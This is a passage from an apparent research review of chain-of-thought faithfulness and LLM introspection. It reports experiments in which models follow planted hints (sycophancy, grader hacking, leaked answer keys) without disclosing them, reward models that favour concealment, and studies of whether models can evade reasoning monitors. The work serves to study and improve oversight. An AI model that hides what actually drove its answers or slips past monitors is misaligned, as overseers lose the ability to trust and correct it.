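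Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models and found 10,276 cases in which a hint influenced the answer. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint least often, in 39.7% of its cases, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale most often, in 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, almost twice the earlier figure, probably in part because Young worded the hints more explicitly and used a broader definition of acknowledgment. The table gives Young's results for five of the hints. The sixth, which moved the target answer to the top of the list, rarely changed an answer.

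| Hint | What the prompt says | One judge | Keywords, then three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | Tags around the question contain an answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader hacking | The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
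| Unethical information | The answer comes from unauthorised access to the key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Both columns of percentages come from the same transcripts. The single judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint, whereas the other method accepted a phrase like "the professor said" without further review. For the professor hint, the choice of method changes the result by 43 points, nearly as much as the gap between the best and worst models. Faithfulness percentages from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers count mentions in the same way.

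### What silence shows

When a hint changes a model's answer but the written reasoning doesn't mention the hint, the model may still have had information about the hint's influence and omitted it. The omission alone therefore doesn't show that the model had no access to that influence.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the thinking that models write with the answers they then show users. Among 10,506 cases where a hint influenced the model, words about the hint appeared only in the thinking in 55.4% and only in the answer in 0.5%. The title slightly overstates the evidence, because a keyword in the thinking shows that the model mentioned the hint, not that it knew the hint's effect. Still, a model that mentioned the hint in its thinking could clearly have mentioned it in its answer.

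Training also changes how often models mention hints. Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek-R1 described the professor's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chatbot built on the same base model. They suspect that the reward models used to train chatbots, which score the whole response, penalise mentioning the influence. When they had GPT-4o act as a reward model, it chose the response that left out the influence in 65% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the model and the hint.

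Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, followed one model, OLMo-3, through its stages of training. After training on worked examples, it often derived the right answer, noticed that the planted key disagreed, and wrote that it would go with the key. After the next stage, which trains on preferences between responses, it followed hints less often but concealed them more, writing a derivation that ended at the hinted answer. A change in the model's writing habits explains this more simply than the model gaining access to its own states in one stage and losing it in the next.

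Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that an omission may just be incompleteness, because a short text cannot list everything that influenced an answer. They sampled a model's reasoning many times and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ samples would mention the hint. For Gemma 3 4B and the professor hint, this was close to 0.9 with 16 samples. That is less impressive than it sounds. If each sample independently mentions the hint with probability $p$, the chance of at least one mention is

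$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

which is already 0.89 when $p$ is 0.13 and $k$ is 16. A model that leaves the hint out seven times in eight would do as well. The result does show that Gemma can produce the mention. With hints in metadata tags or in black squares beside the answers, extra samples hardly helped the smaller models.

### What a mention shows

A mention of the professor's opinion is useful to someone monitoring the model, but it is weak evidence that the model has access to an internal state, because the opinion is in the prompt and any reader could name it as a likely influence.

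Suppose a researcher adds a hint to 1,000 questions and it changes 200 answers. The model credits the hint in 120 of those 200 cases, or 60%. If it also credits the hint in 480 of the other 800 cases, the rate there is 60% too. A reader who sees the model credit the hint should then put the chance that the hint changed the answer at 20%, the same as before reading it. If the model credits the hint in only 40 of the other 800 cases, or 5%, that chance rises to 120 in 160, or 75%. A study that examined only the changed answers would report 60% in both cases.

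Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, point out that a model could score perfectly on the older kind of test by repeating its entire input as the explanation, since it would then never omit an influential word. They inserted random words into questions and measured how far each one moved the model's probabilities, from $P$ to $Q$:

$$\text{TVD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|$$

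They then correlated this distance with whether the explanation mentioned the word. In one example, describing some horses as "joyous" moved Llama 2 70B's probabilities by 0.7 on the question of whether they were scrawny, and its explanation mentioned the word. The same model left out influential words 24.1% of the time on a set of common-sense questions, compared with 29.3% on a set that asks whether one sentence follows from another. But the correlation was only 0.083 on the common-sense questions, compared with 0.411 on the other set. The common-sense explanations repeated much of the question, including words that had made no difference. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) applies a similar correlation to models that also read images.

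Chua and Evans's figures allow this comparison for reasoning models. Per 1,000 prompts, the professor changed 140 of DeepSeek-R1's answers, and the model acknowledged this in about 83 of them (59%). Of all such acknowledgments, 63% were correct, which implies a total of about 132. The other 49 or so therefore came from the 860 prompts where the professor had not changed the answer, a rate of 6%.

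The gap between 59% and 6% flatters the model. In most of those 860 cases it gave an answer other than the professor's, and a model that has just chosen A will hardly credit the professor for making it choose B. A fairer comparison uses the quarter or so of prompts where the professor named the answer the model would have given anyway. Even if every false acknowledgment fell in this group, the rate for DeepSeek-R1 would be about 19%. The same calculation for all three reasoning models gives roughly these figures:

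| Model | Credits the hint when it changed the answer | When it did not | When it matched the model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59% | 6% | At most 19% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 47% | 3% | At most 11% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 68% | 14% | At most 49% |

The mention tracks the influence for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, but may track it only loosely for Gemini, which has the highest rate in the first column.

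Written reasoning can accurately track what influenced an answer without the model having second-order access to its internal state. Suppose a model writes that Mississippian seems the best fit, then that the professor chose Hohokam, and then answers Hohokam. The influence is visible in the text, so the model may just be reading its own output. A persuasive hint is also more likely both to change the answer and to be mentioned in the reasoning, which would produce a correlation between the two even if the model never assessed its own reasons.

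It is harder for a model to tell whether it would have given the same answer without the hint. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models overwhelmingly fail to estimate this. It proposes letting the model query a fresh copy of itself with the biasing information removed. This gives the model the right answer, but anyone else who can query the model could find out the same way.

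### Editing the reasoning

Other tests change the reasoning instead of the prompt. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut a model's reasoning short after each sentence and asked for the answer immediately. In a second test, they inserted a mistake into the reasoning and let the model continue. If the answer stays the same, the model was probably not relying on what it wrote.

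Lanham and colleagues found that their 175-billion-parameter model relied on its written reasoning much more on some tasks than on others. The reasoning changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems and less than 10% of the time on three sets of easier science questions. On seven of eight tasks, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than the large model's, perhaps because the large model could more often answer without reasoning first. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, which gave the model extra computation but no content, accuracy did not improve. Paraphrasing the reasoning barely affected accuracy, which is evidence against the model hiding information in the exact wording. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) extends this approach by corrupting single reasoning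 steps while also reading the model's internal states.

These tests establish that the text influences the answer. They leave open what influenced the text. Zaman and Srivastava connect the two by taking reasoning $c_h$ that a model wrote after seeing a hint, but which never mentions the hint, and placing it under the question $x$ without the hint. If $c$ is the ordinary reasoning and $p_h$ the probability of the hinted answer, the indirect effect is

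$$\text{NIE} = \mathbb{E}\big[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\big]$$

For the professor hint, this effect was reliably different from zero in all three of their smaller models on all three sets of questions. The reasoning therefore carried part of the hint's influence to the answer without mentioning the hint. Zaman and Srivastava take this as evidence that such reasoning can be faithful, and it does count against the view that the text has no effect on the answer. But if a model argues for Hohokam only because a professor said "Hohokam", and its reasoning doesn't mention the professor, that reasoning is unfaithful about that cause under the definition used here.

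In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted a cause into the model's reasoning. They asked for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, that nearly always included Einstein. They then started the model's thinking with an instruction to avoid Einstein, giving either a mild reason (pseudoscientific groups had co-opted his name) or an extreme one (he was human, and the model hated humans). After the model responded, they asked it why Einstein was missing.

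| Model | Named the expected item after the extreme reason | Disclosed the extreme reason | Disclosed the mild reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

There were as many follow-up questions as insertions, so the disclosure rates seem to include runs where the model had resisted and named the item anyway. DeepSeek-R1 resisted the mild reason 43.6% of the time, so its disclosure rate among the answers that changed could be as high as 63%. For the extreme reason, the same correction raises the rate only to about 7%.

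All three models disclosed the mild reason far more often than the extreme one, although Hao and colleagues had inserted both in the same place. A trained reluctance to write "I hate humans" would explain this more easily than an inability to find the cause. One disclosure refers to a private "think" section that contained the instruction. Even full disclosure would have shown only that a model can find a sentence in its own earlier text.

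### Reasoning that does the work

Scott Emmons and colleagues, in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), distinguish reasoning that justifies an answer the model has already reached from reasoning that computes the answer. A model can copy a hinted answer from a tag without writing anything about it. But if the hint is an arithmetic rule that the model cannot work out in one pass through its layers, it has to write out the steps to follow the hint.

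Emmons and colleagues tested this on Gemini models, and Dhoot and colleagues on eleven models from six families. They measured how often a model followed a hint without acknowledging it, then subtracted how often it chose the same answer with no hint. For GPT-5.5, the difference was 0.38 with simple hints and 0.05 with complex ones. For most models, it was near zero with complex hints. Claude Opus 4.8 often followed complex hints but nearly always acknowledged them. A low figure can also occur because a model could not decode the hint, or because it was less likely to use the hint once it had to reason openly. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

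Dhoot and colleagues also measured how much each model needed written reasoning, by subtracting its accuracy when it had to answer immediately from its accuracy with reasoning. For multiplication of large numbers, the difference was 0.44 to 0.56 for GPT-5.5 but at most 0.12 for Claude Opus 4.8. Some models can do silently what others have to write down, so this protection has to be checked for each model. Models usually wrote out their use of a hint even when they didn't need to. That helps monitoring, but training could remove this habit more easily than it could remove a model's need to write out its reasoning.

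Text of this kind can be informative without any second-order access. A woman who multiplies 347 by 86 on paper writes 2,082 and 27,760 and adds them to get 29,842. Anyone looking over her shoulder learns how she got the answer, because the calculation took place on the page. She need not have had a single thought about her own thinking. A model's written steps can play the same part:

$$\text{state} \rightarrow \text{written step} \rightarrow \text{answer}$$

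A written reasoning step is part of the computation itself, not a report about it. It reveals only the part of the work done in writing. A model may write out a multiplication correctly and give no sign of why it chose to follow a hint.

### Outside readers and causes missing from the prompt

A useful control is to give an outside model the same prompt and ask it to guess what caused the answer. If the prompt contains a planted hint, such as a professor's opinion, the outside model will identify it at once, so the original model can't do much better by mentioning it. An outside model will have more difficulty telling whether the hint changed the answer in a particular case.

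Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, studied cases where the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. GPT-5 nano read the full reasoning and judged whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. A probe trained on the model's activations at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5 nano. A second probe, which predicted before the reasoning began whether the model would switch to the hinted answer, did about as well as GPT-5 nano did with the full text.

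The activations thus carry information about the influence that this reader could not get from the text. It is less clear how much of that information concerns the hint, because hints mostly change answers that the model is unsure of, and a probe could do well by detecting uncertainty. The probes were also trained on thousands of labelled cases, so a text classifier trained on the same cases would be a fairer comparison than a small general-purpose model.

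Researchers can also keep the cause out of the prompt, for example by using a steering vector to push a model towards option B. If the reasoning mentioned a pull towards B before showing any sign of one, the remark could not have come from the prompt or the earlier text, though causal bypassing would still be possible. Fine-tuning can plant a hidden cause too. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) trains preferences into models and tests whether the same internal mechanism drives both their choices and their descriptions of those choices. The models acquired the preferences much earlier in training than they learned to describe them faithfully.

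Two 2026 papers proposed checking whether a self-report stays the same when only irrelevant context changes. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) gave four frontier models an impossible task and a tool that did nothing to help, described either as clearing "internal buffers" or in neutral terms. Szeider argues that a faithful self-report should not depend on which description the model has read, but the models' self-reports did. One can reply that reading about relief changes a model's activations even if the task stays the same, so the internal state may not have stayed fixed.

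Konrad (2026), in *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models*, fixes the intervention instead. Konrad made steering vectors for joy, anger, fear and calm, and recorded how each of three models answered questions while steered. The unsteered model then had to predict what it would say if steered towards, for example, joy. Some prompts also contained example answers from a different vector, such as anger. If $R$ is the prediction, $Y_\tau$ the real answer under the named vector and $Y_\sigma$ the answer under the wrong one, the pull towards the wrong source is

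$$\Delta = S(R, Y_\sigma) - S(R, Y_\tau)$$

where $S$ measures the overlap in content words. A prediction fixed by the named intervention should not move towards $Y_\sigma$ when the examples change.

| Examples in the prompt | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.025 | −0.022 | −0.012 |
| Four from the wrong vector | +0.030 | +0.044 | +0.114 |
| *For scale: the real steered answer* | −0.957 | −0.751 | −0.900 |

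All three models moved towards the wrong examples. In a separate version, the models first stated which vector the examples came from. The shift towards the wrong examples was indistinguishable from zero when the models labelled them correctly, but it returned in Gemma and Llama when Konrad had them use a false label.

Even with no misleading examples (the top row), the predictions were barely closer to the right answer than to the wrong one, so there was little accurate self-prediction to disrupt. Word overlap may understate the models' success, since two cheerful answers can share few words. A more basic limitation is that the model making the prediction was not steered, so it had no joyful state to detect. The test therefore measures prediction of behaviour rather than access to a present state.

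Konrad's requirement is still worth adding to other experiments, but stability alone proves little, because a model could pass by reading the word "joy" in the question and always describing a cheerful answer. The requirement would be harder to meet if the vector were active while the model answered and the prompt did not name it. A grounded report would then have to change with the vector and stay the same when the examples changed.

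## Self-reports compared with outside observers

Even if a model's reports tracked its internal state and were unaffected by misleading examples, as Konrad requires, an outsider might be able to give the same reports. We can test this by having an outsider try, as psychologists were already doing with people in the 1970s.

### Observers in psychology

In one experiment that Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the rightmost pair about four times as often as the leftmost, explained the choice by the quality of the fabric, and denied that position had mattered. In another experiment, people memorised word pairs and then answered questions. Some of the pairs could influence the answers. Learning "ocean" and "moon", for instance, made people more likely to name Tide as a detergent. Nisbett and Wilson asked the participants which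 pairs had influenced them, and asked outside observers which pairs probably would. The two groups' guesses agreed closely with each other but hardly at all with the real effects.

The participants' agreement with the observers is more informative than their errors. If the participants had been wrong but less wrong than the observers, they would have had some access to the causes of their answers. Since they did no better, they were probably using the same common-sense theories as everyone else. If both groups do badly, the participants have no useful access to the cause in question. If both do well, we can't tell whether the participants have access, because the observers got the answer without it.

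Researchers cannot ask animals for self-reports. In *Rhesus Monkeys Know When They Remember* (2001), Robert Hampton showed monkeys an image and, after a delay, let them either take a memory test for a food they liked or decline the test for a food they liked less. The monkeys scored higher on tests they had chosen than on tests he made them take, and they declined more often when he had shown no image. They had to choose before the test appeared, so they could not have been reacting to how hard it looked.

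Peter Carruthers replied in 2008 that findings of this kind can be explained without metacognition. A faint memory may produce a weaker inclination to take the test, with nothing in the monkey representing the memory as faint. Both accounts predict the same choices, so more behavioural data of the same kind could not decide between them. Singh and colleagues write that progress came from combining behaviour with neural evidence, and they cite Adam Kepecs and colleagues (2008). Kepecs's team recorded from neurons in rats' brains while the rats judged mixtures of smells. Some neurons' firing tracked how likely the rat's choice was to be wrong, before the rat learned the outcome. Researchers could study this signal separately from the choice. A sceptic can still ask whether the signal is about the rat's decision or just about the smell.

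### Predicting one's own behaviour

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) gave language models a version of the observer test. They asked a model what the second character of its response would be if it had to complete the phrase "Near the summits of Mount". If it would write "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". For other prompts, they asked whether its response would be an even number, or whether it would favour wealth. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

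Untrained models did about as well as always giving the most common answer would. Binder and colleagues therefore trained each model on 30,000 questions about its own behaviour, and trained a second model on the same number of questions about the first model's behaviour. They tested both on kinds of prompt that were not in the training data. The table also includes a separate test, in which the models predicted whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would change Llama's answer.

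| Model whose behaviour is predicted | What is predicted | The model itself | Outside model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Properties of short answers | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | Properties of short answers | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Whether it will be swayed | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) |

In the top two rows, each model predicts its own behavior better than the other model does, so the advantage can't come from one of them being more capable. It doesn't seem to come from the outside model having too little training data either, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. The weaker GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 points over an outside model at predicting itself.

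Two further results suggest that the models were doing more than recalling facts about themselves. The training data gave only each model's most likely answer, yet the trained models also learned how likely the alternatives were. In one task, the average error in Llama's predicted probabilities fell from 23.0 to 8.7 points after training on its own behaviour, but only to 21.3 after training on another model's. Binder and colleagues also took the GPT-4o that they had trained to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, none of which involved self-prediction. This also changed its answers to other prompts. On those prompts, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If it had relied on a stored description of its old behaviour, its predictions would have matched the old behaviour more often than the new.

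Binder and colleagues suggest self-simulation as the mechanism:

$$\text{prompt} \rightarrow \text{"Fuji"} \rightarrow \text{"u"}$$

This would explain why the models failed to predict properties such as the sentiment of a film review they would write, since they could hardly compose a whole review before starting their reply. It may also explain the tie in the bottom row of the table, where a model would have to simulate an answer, a challenge and a second answer. Both models did well there, so the tie doesn't show that Llama lacks access to its own tendency to give in when challenged. GPT-4o may have learned which questions make models change their answers.

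Self-simulation involves nothing second-order. The model's advantage also disappears if the outsider can run the model. Song and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence of privileged access, but it is doubtful that the result meets their own definition, because a third party could run the model on the original prompt and read off the second letter with about the same amount of computation. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that this would be the simpler way to find the letter.

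### Describing trained tendencies

In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, such as choosing a gamble over a smaller guaranteed reward, without describing the behaviour in the training data. The models could then describe it. For example, a model trained to write code with security flaws could state that its code was insecure.

Such reports may come from a self-description the model learned in training. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) accept this as a possible explanation of Betley's result. They think the reports reflect either introspective access or at least a learned disposition to describe oneself as risk-seeking.

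Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of Betley's experiments to find the smallest change that would produce the self-descriptions. Adding a single vector to the activations at one layer was enough. With a vector optimised to produce the trained behaviour, the model correctly described its tendency in 100% of answers for risky choices, 87% for insecure code, and 66% and 61% for two versions of a game in which it tries to make the other player say a secret word. These figures match or slightly exceed those for the fine-tuned models. The vectors for risk and insecure code pointed in nearly unrelated directions, and using one in place of the other produced the matching self-description only 10% to 22% of the time.

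This makes a separately stored description less likely, since one added vector seems to produce both the behaviour and the report. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness (2026)* notes a similar result and suggests that the mechanism may be related to the one behind reports of injected concepts. But first-order leakage would explain the result equally well. One test question asks for a one-word answer to "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" A vector that makes the model favour risky options should also make it more likely to answer "risk", whether or not it represents anything about its own preferences. A useful control would be to ask the same question about somebody else. If the altered model also expects the user's sister to prefer risk, the vector is probably not specific to what the model represents about itself.

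#### Reports of random weights

Plunkett and colleagues tested reports that are harder to produce by leaning towards one word. They invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for instance, was always choosing between condos. Each option $o$ had five attributes, such as ceiling height, and the decision-maker preferred the option with the higher score

$$U(o) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \omega_i\, o_i$$

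where $o_i$ is the value of attribute $i$, rescaled, and $\omega_i$ is a weight drawn at random between −100 and 100. Macbeth was therefore as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker, without ever showing the models the weights. They then had the models make new choices and used logistic regression to estimate the weights the models were using. These estimates correlated with the intended weights at .84 and .87. They used separate conversations to ask the models how heavily they weighed each attribute, so the models could not look back at their choices.

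The table gives the correlation between the reported weights and the weights in use. A correlation of 1 means a perfect linear relation, and 0 means no linear relation.

| Which model gives the report | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, never trained on these choices | .10 | −.01 |
| Model trained on the choices | .54 | .50 |
| Same model, also trained to report other weights accurately | .74 | .75 |

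The original model serves as an outside observer that can draw only on common sense, and its failure shows that common sense was not enough. A correlation of .54 means that the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the weights. Because the estimated weights contain noise, even perfect reports would have had a correlation below 1. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues know of for people is about .80.

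Training the models to report also helped when they spoke for 100 new characters whose preferences nobody had trained into them. The correlations rose from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for GPT-4o mini. This result is weaker evidence of access than the one with random weights, because another model could probably make a decent guess at these weights if, for example, the first model chooses breakfast cereal for Jean Valjean by considering what such a man would like.

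Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge the stored-description objection. They say that they did not test whether the models introspect, and that fine-tuning on the choices may also have disposed the models to report the weights accurately. The prompts ask the model to imagine that it is Macbeth, so its reports may describe a character. The model may have learned that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings and used this fact both to choose and to report.

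Singh and colleagues consider this the most carefully controlled positive result in the literature, and they too leave the question open. They also point out that an outsider who can sample the model's choices can estimate the weights, as the experimenters did. Because the weights are random, an outsider who sees only one conversation cannot work them out, but one who collects a few thousand choices can estimate them. The model's own answer is less accurate than that estimate but takes only one question, so whether the model has an advantage over this outsider depends on how one counts the amount of data each needs.

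### Guessing the temperature

Comșa and Shanahan's example of a model that correctly judged its own sampling temperature, described earlier, had no outside observer. Temperature $T$ enters only after the last layer, when the program turns the model's scores into probabilities:

$$P(t) = \frac{e^{z_t / T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u / T}}$$

A high temperature $T$ makes unlikely tokens more likely to be sampled. Gemini gave a correct answer about its temperature when it was low, but when Comșa and Shanahan raised the temperature and repeated the question, it answered that it had no such parameter.

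Song and colleagues ran a larger version with four GPT and Gemini models. They asked each model to write a "factual" sentence, a "crazy" sentence or just a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), and then to judge whether its temperature was high or low. They varied the real temperature from 0 to 2. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real temperature. Three of the four also answered "high" more often after writing about an imaginary animal.

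Song and colleagues took sentences written at very low or very high temperatures and had all four models judge whether the temperature was low or high, given the sentence and a description of the request. The writers' own judgements were no more accurate than those of other models, and neither group did better than guessing. The writer was at a disadvantage because it gave its judgement in the same response as the sentence, at the same temperature, and a high temperature can garble both. The outside judges all ran at temperature 0. But a model that judged its own sentences at temperature 0 had no advantage over other models either.

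Self-reports and outside judgments were equally poor here, which is good evidence that these models had no useful access to their temperature in this task. They could have done better, because the activations at earlier positions carry information about which tokens the model favoured there. If the sampling program kept choosing tokens with low scores, the temperature was probably high. An outsider with different preferences would find this harder to notice. The models apparently didn't use this clue and judged by how strange the sentence sounded.

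### Labels computed from activations

Temperature is a setting outside the network. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, asked models to report on the activations themselves, borrowing the idea of neurofeedback, in which people see a live reading of their own brain activity. They took sentences describing moral or immoral acts, ran each through the model, and averaged the activations at one layer into a vector $\bar{h}$. They then chose a direction $w$ and labelled the sentence by the size of

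$$s = w \cdot \bar{h}$$

with 1 for high values and 0 for low ones. The model saw a series of sentences with their labels and had to predict the label of a new sentence.

In some tests, $w$ was a probe trained to separate moral from immoral sentences, and in others it was a principal component, one of the directions along which the activations vary most. Llama 3.1 8B improved as it saw more examples. It did best with the morality probe, and did better with components that explain more of the variation. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can monitor a small part of their own activity, but they don't claim to have found abilities beyond those that models show in ordinary learning from examples.

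That caveat matters because a model can learn the labels without monitoring its internal state. If high values mostly go with kind acts, the model can label the new sentence by whether the act is kind, and so can anyone who reads the examples. Singh and colleagues tested this in two ways.

Singh and colleagues shuffled the moral labels before fitting the morality probe. The new probe still defined a direction in the model's activations, which a model with access to those activations could in principle have reported, but the direction no longer corresponded to anything recognisable in the sentences. The models' accuracy fell nearly to that of always giving the more common label. A probe can fit any labels when there are so few sentences relative to the size of the activations, so they repeated the test with more sentences on a Qwen model that accepts longer prompts, and got the same result.

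For the principal components, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the average of the input embeddings, the vectors that a model looks up for each token before its first layer. This average contains no information about word order or about anything the model computes from the words. The classifier still predicted the first component's labels at least as well as the models themselves did, and results for the other components were similar.

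The shuffled labels may be an unfair test, because people cannot report the activity of an arbitrary set of neurons either, and nobody concludes from this that people can't introspect. A model might represent some of its states and still fail on a meaningless direction, which would fit Ji-An and colleagues' view that only some directions are reportable. The control does show that the original success depended on meaning that was also available in the sentences. A fairer test might keep the original morality probe and score the model only on sentences that the probe misclassifies. If the probe labels a cruel act as kind, a model that monitors its activations should agree with the probe, while a model that judges the act should disagree.

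#### Competing beliefs

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, used labels that seem closer to a mental state. Their prompts contradict a fact that the model knows, for instance by citing the BBC as a source for the claim that the capital of France is New York. As the model reasons towards an answer, they measure how strongly its activations carry "Paris" and "New York". To do this, they copy an activation into a second run of the model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and check whether the resulting text mentions the city. If $\psi$ is 1 when it does and 0 when it doesn't, the dominance of a belief $b$ over a response $g$ is

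$$\text{BD}(g,b) = \frac{1}{|g| \cdot L}\sum_i \sum_\ell \psi(h_i^\ell, b)$$

which is the share of activations, across all $|g|$ positions and $L$ layers, from which the model can produce the city's name. Strengthening one of the two beliefs inside the model steered its final answer 66.7% to 85.4% of the time, so these states do influence what it writes.

To test for monitoring, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues sorted the dominance scores into three groups and asked the model to predict the group for a new case after 30 examples. Singh and colleagues obtained their data and trained classifiers on the input embeddings of just two names. One classifier received the subject and the false answer ("France" and "New York"), and the other received the true and the false answer. Neither saw the rest of the prompt, so neither could tell that there was a conflict. These are the accuracies when each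 group is equally common in the test:

| Who predicts the group | Llama 3 70B, true answer | Llama 3 70B, false answer | Gemma 3 27B, true answer | Gemma 3 27B, false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| The model, from 30 examples | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Classifier with subject and false answer | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Classifier with true and false answer | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

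The classifiers do at least as well as the models in every column. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers detect something simple, such as how common a name is, because models tend to hold on to facts about well-known things. The classifiers learned from 450 cases and the models from only 30, so the models might come out ahead with equal training. But the models' scores are modest, and an outside observer that sees only two names can match them, so the scores alone aren't evidence that the models consulted their beliefs.

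Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also injected a vector for the false answer. The model then predicted higher dominance for the false answer and lower dominance for the true one. They take this as causal evidence of monitoring. Singh and colleagues reply that if the model bases its prediction on the two names, using a vector to change how it processes one name will also change the prediction.

### Holding the text fixed

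Ji-An and colleagues also asked models to change their activations on request, by imitating the examples with one of the two labels. Models could do this, but when they wrote their own sentence, they could succeed by writing about something kind. The effect was much smaller when the experimenters supplied the sentence, and even then the models could tell from the labelled examples what change to aim for.

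*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) removed both clues. The model had to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and received a score from 0 to 100 after each turn. It was told to try to raise the score but given no hint of what the score measured. In one condition, the score was higher when a probe classed the model's activations as, for example, positive in sentiment. In another it was higher for the opposite class, and in a third it was random.

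In the middle layer, the sentiment activations became more positive over the session in all three conditions, including the one that rewarded negativity. When Aoki and colleagues asked the models whether the sentence was positive or negative, the models' answers also became more positive. Without the random scores, the drift in the first condition could have been mistaken for self-control. Across four models and three sets of sentences, some differences between conditions were statistically significant, but small and inconsistent. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) extended the test to ten models and found small but significant control in three.

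Positive results of this kind would be hard for an outsider to match from the sentence alone, but the outsider also has the scores. If the program always picks the most likely token, the same conversation produces the same activations every time. Anyone with a copy of the model could therefore recover them by running the transcript again, though this takes much more work than reading it. They could recover Ji-An's labels and the competing beliefs in the same way. An experimenter can make the transcript insufficient only by changing the activations directly and leaving the text as it was.

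## Injecting a concept and asking whether the model notices

In concept injection, researchers add a concept to a model's activations and ask whether the model notices. Lindsey used this design on nine Claude models, and most later work on the question either copies or disputes his protocol.

### The protocol

Lindsey chose 50 words at random and made a vector for each, using the "Tell me about" prompts described earlier. He added each vector at the layer it came from.

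In the prompt, a researcher tells the model that they can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half of the trials. The model answers "Ok". The researcher then asks whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. Lindsey added the vector from the line break before this question through the end of the model's reply.

Claude Sonnet 4 graded the replies. A reply counted as a success only if the model wrote coherently, said it noticed an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and identified the concept correctly. The order requirement excludes replies in which the model could have worked out the answer from its own text. In one such reply, the model first denied any injection, then wrote that its mental state felt like "my typical amphitheaters", remarked that this was odd, and changed its answer to yes.

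Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials when Lindsey injected a concept at strength 2, about two-thirds of the way through the network. He found this layer and strength by trying many, so 20% is a best case. Abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal" worked best. None of the production models claimed to detect a concept in 100 trials without an injection.

The zero false-alarm rate depends on how developers train a model after it has learned to predict text. Base models, which have had no such training, fairly often claimed to detect a concept on trials without an injection, and none scored above its own false-alarm rate. Some versions of Claude that Anthropic had trained to refuse less also raised many false alarms.

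Lindsey also injected random vectors. These had no effect until he made them as large as a concept vector at strength 8, and even then Opus 4.1 claimed a detection on only 9 of 100 trials. Size alone therefore doesn't explain the results with concept vectors, although Ferrara points out that one vector may damage the model's processing more than another of equal size. Concept vectors with their signs reversed worked about as well as the originals once Lindsey raised the strength to 4. After random or reversed vectors, the model named things like "mirror", "water" and "Pennsylvania", and Lindsey found no pattern in these answers.

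### Why detection is better evidence than identification

A "bread" vector makes the word "bread" more likely in almost any sentence. Once a model has written that it detects a thought about something, first-order leakage can lead it to name "bread" as the topic, as in the "love" example.

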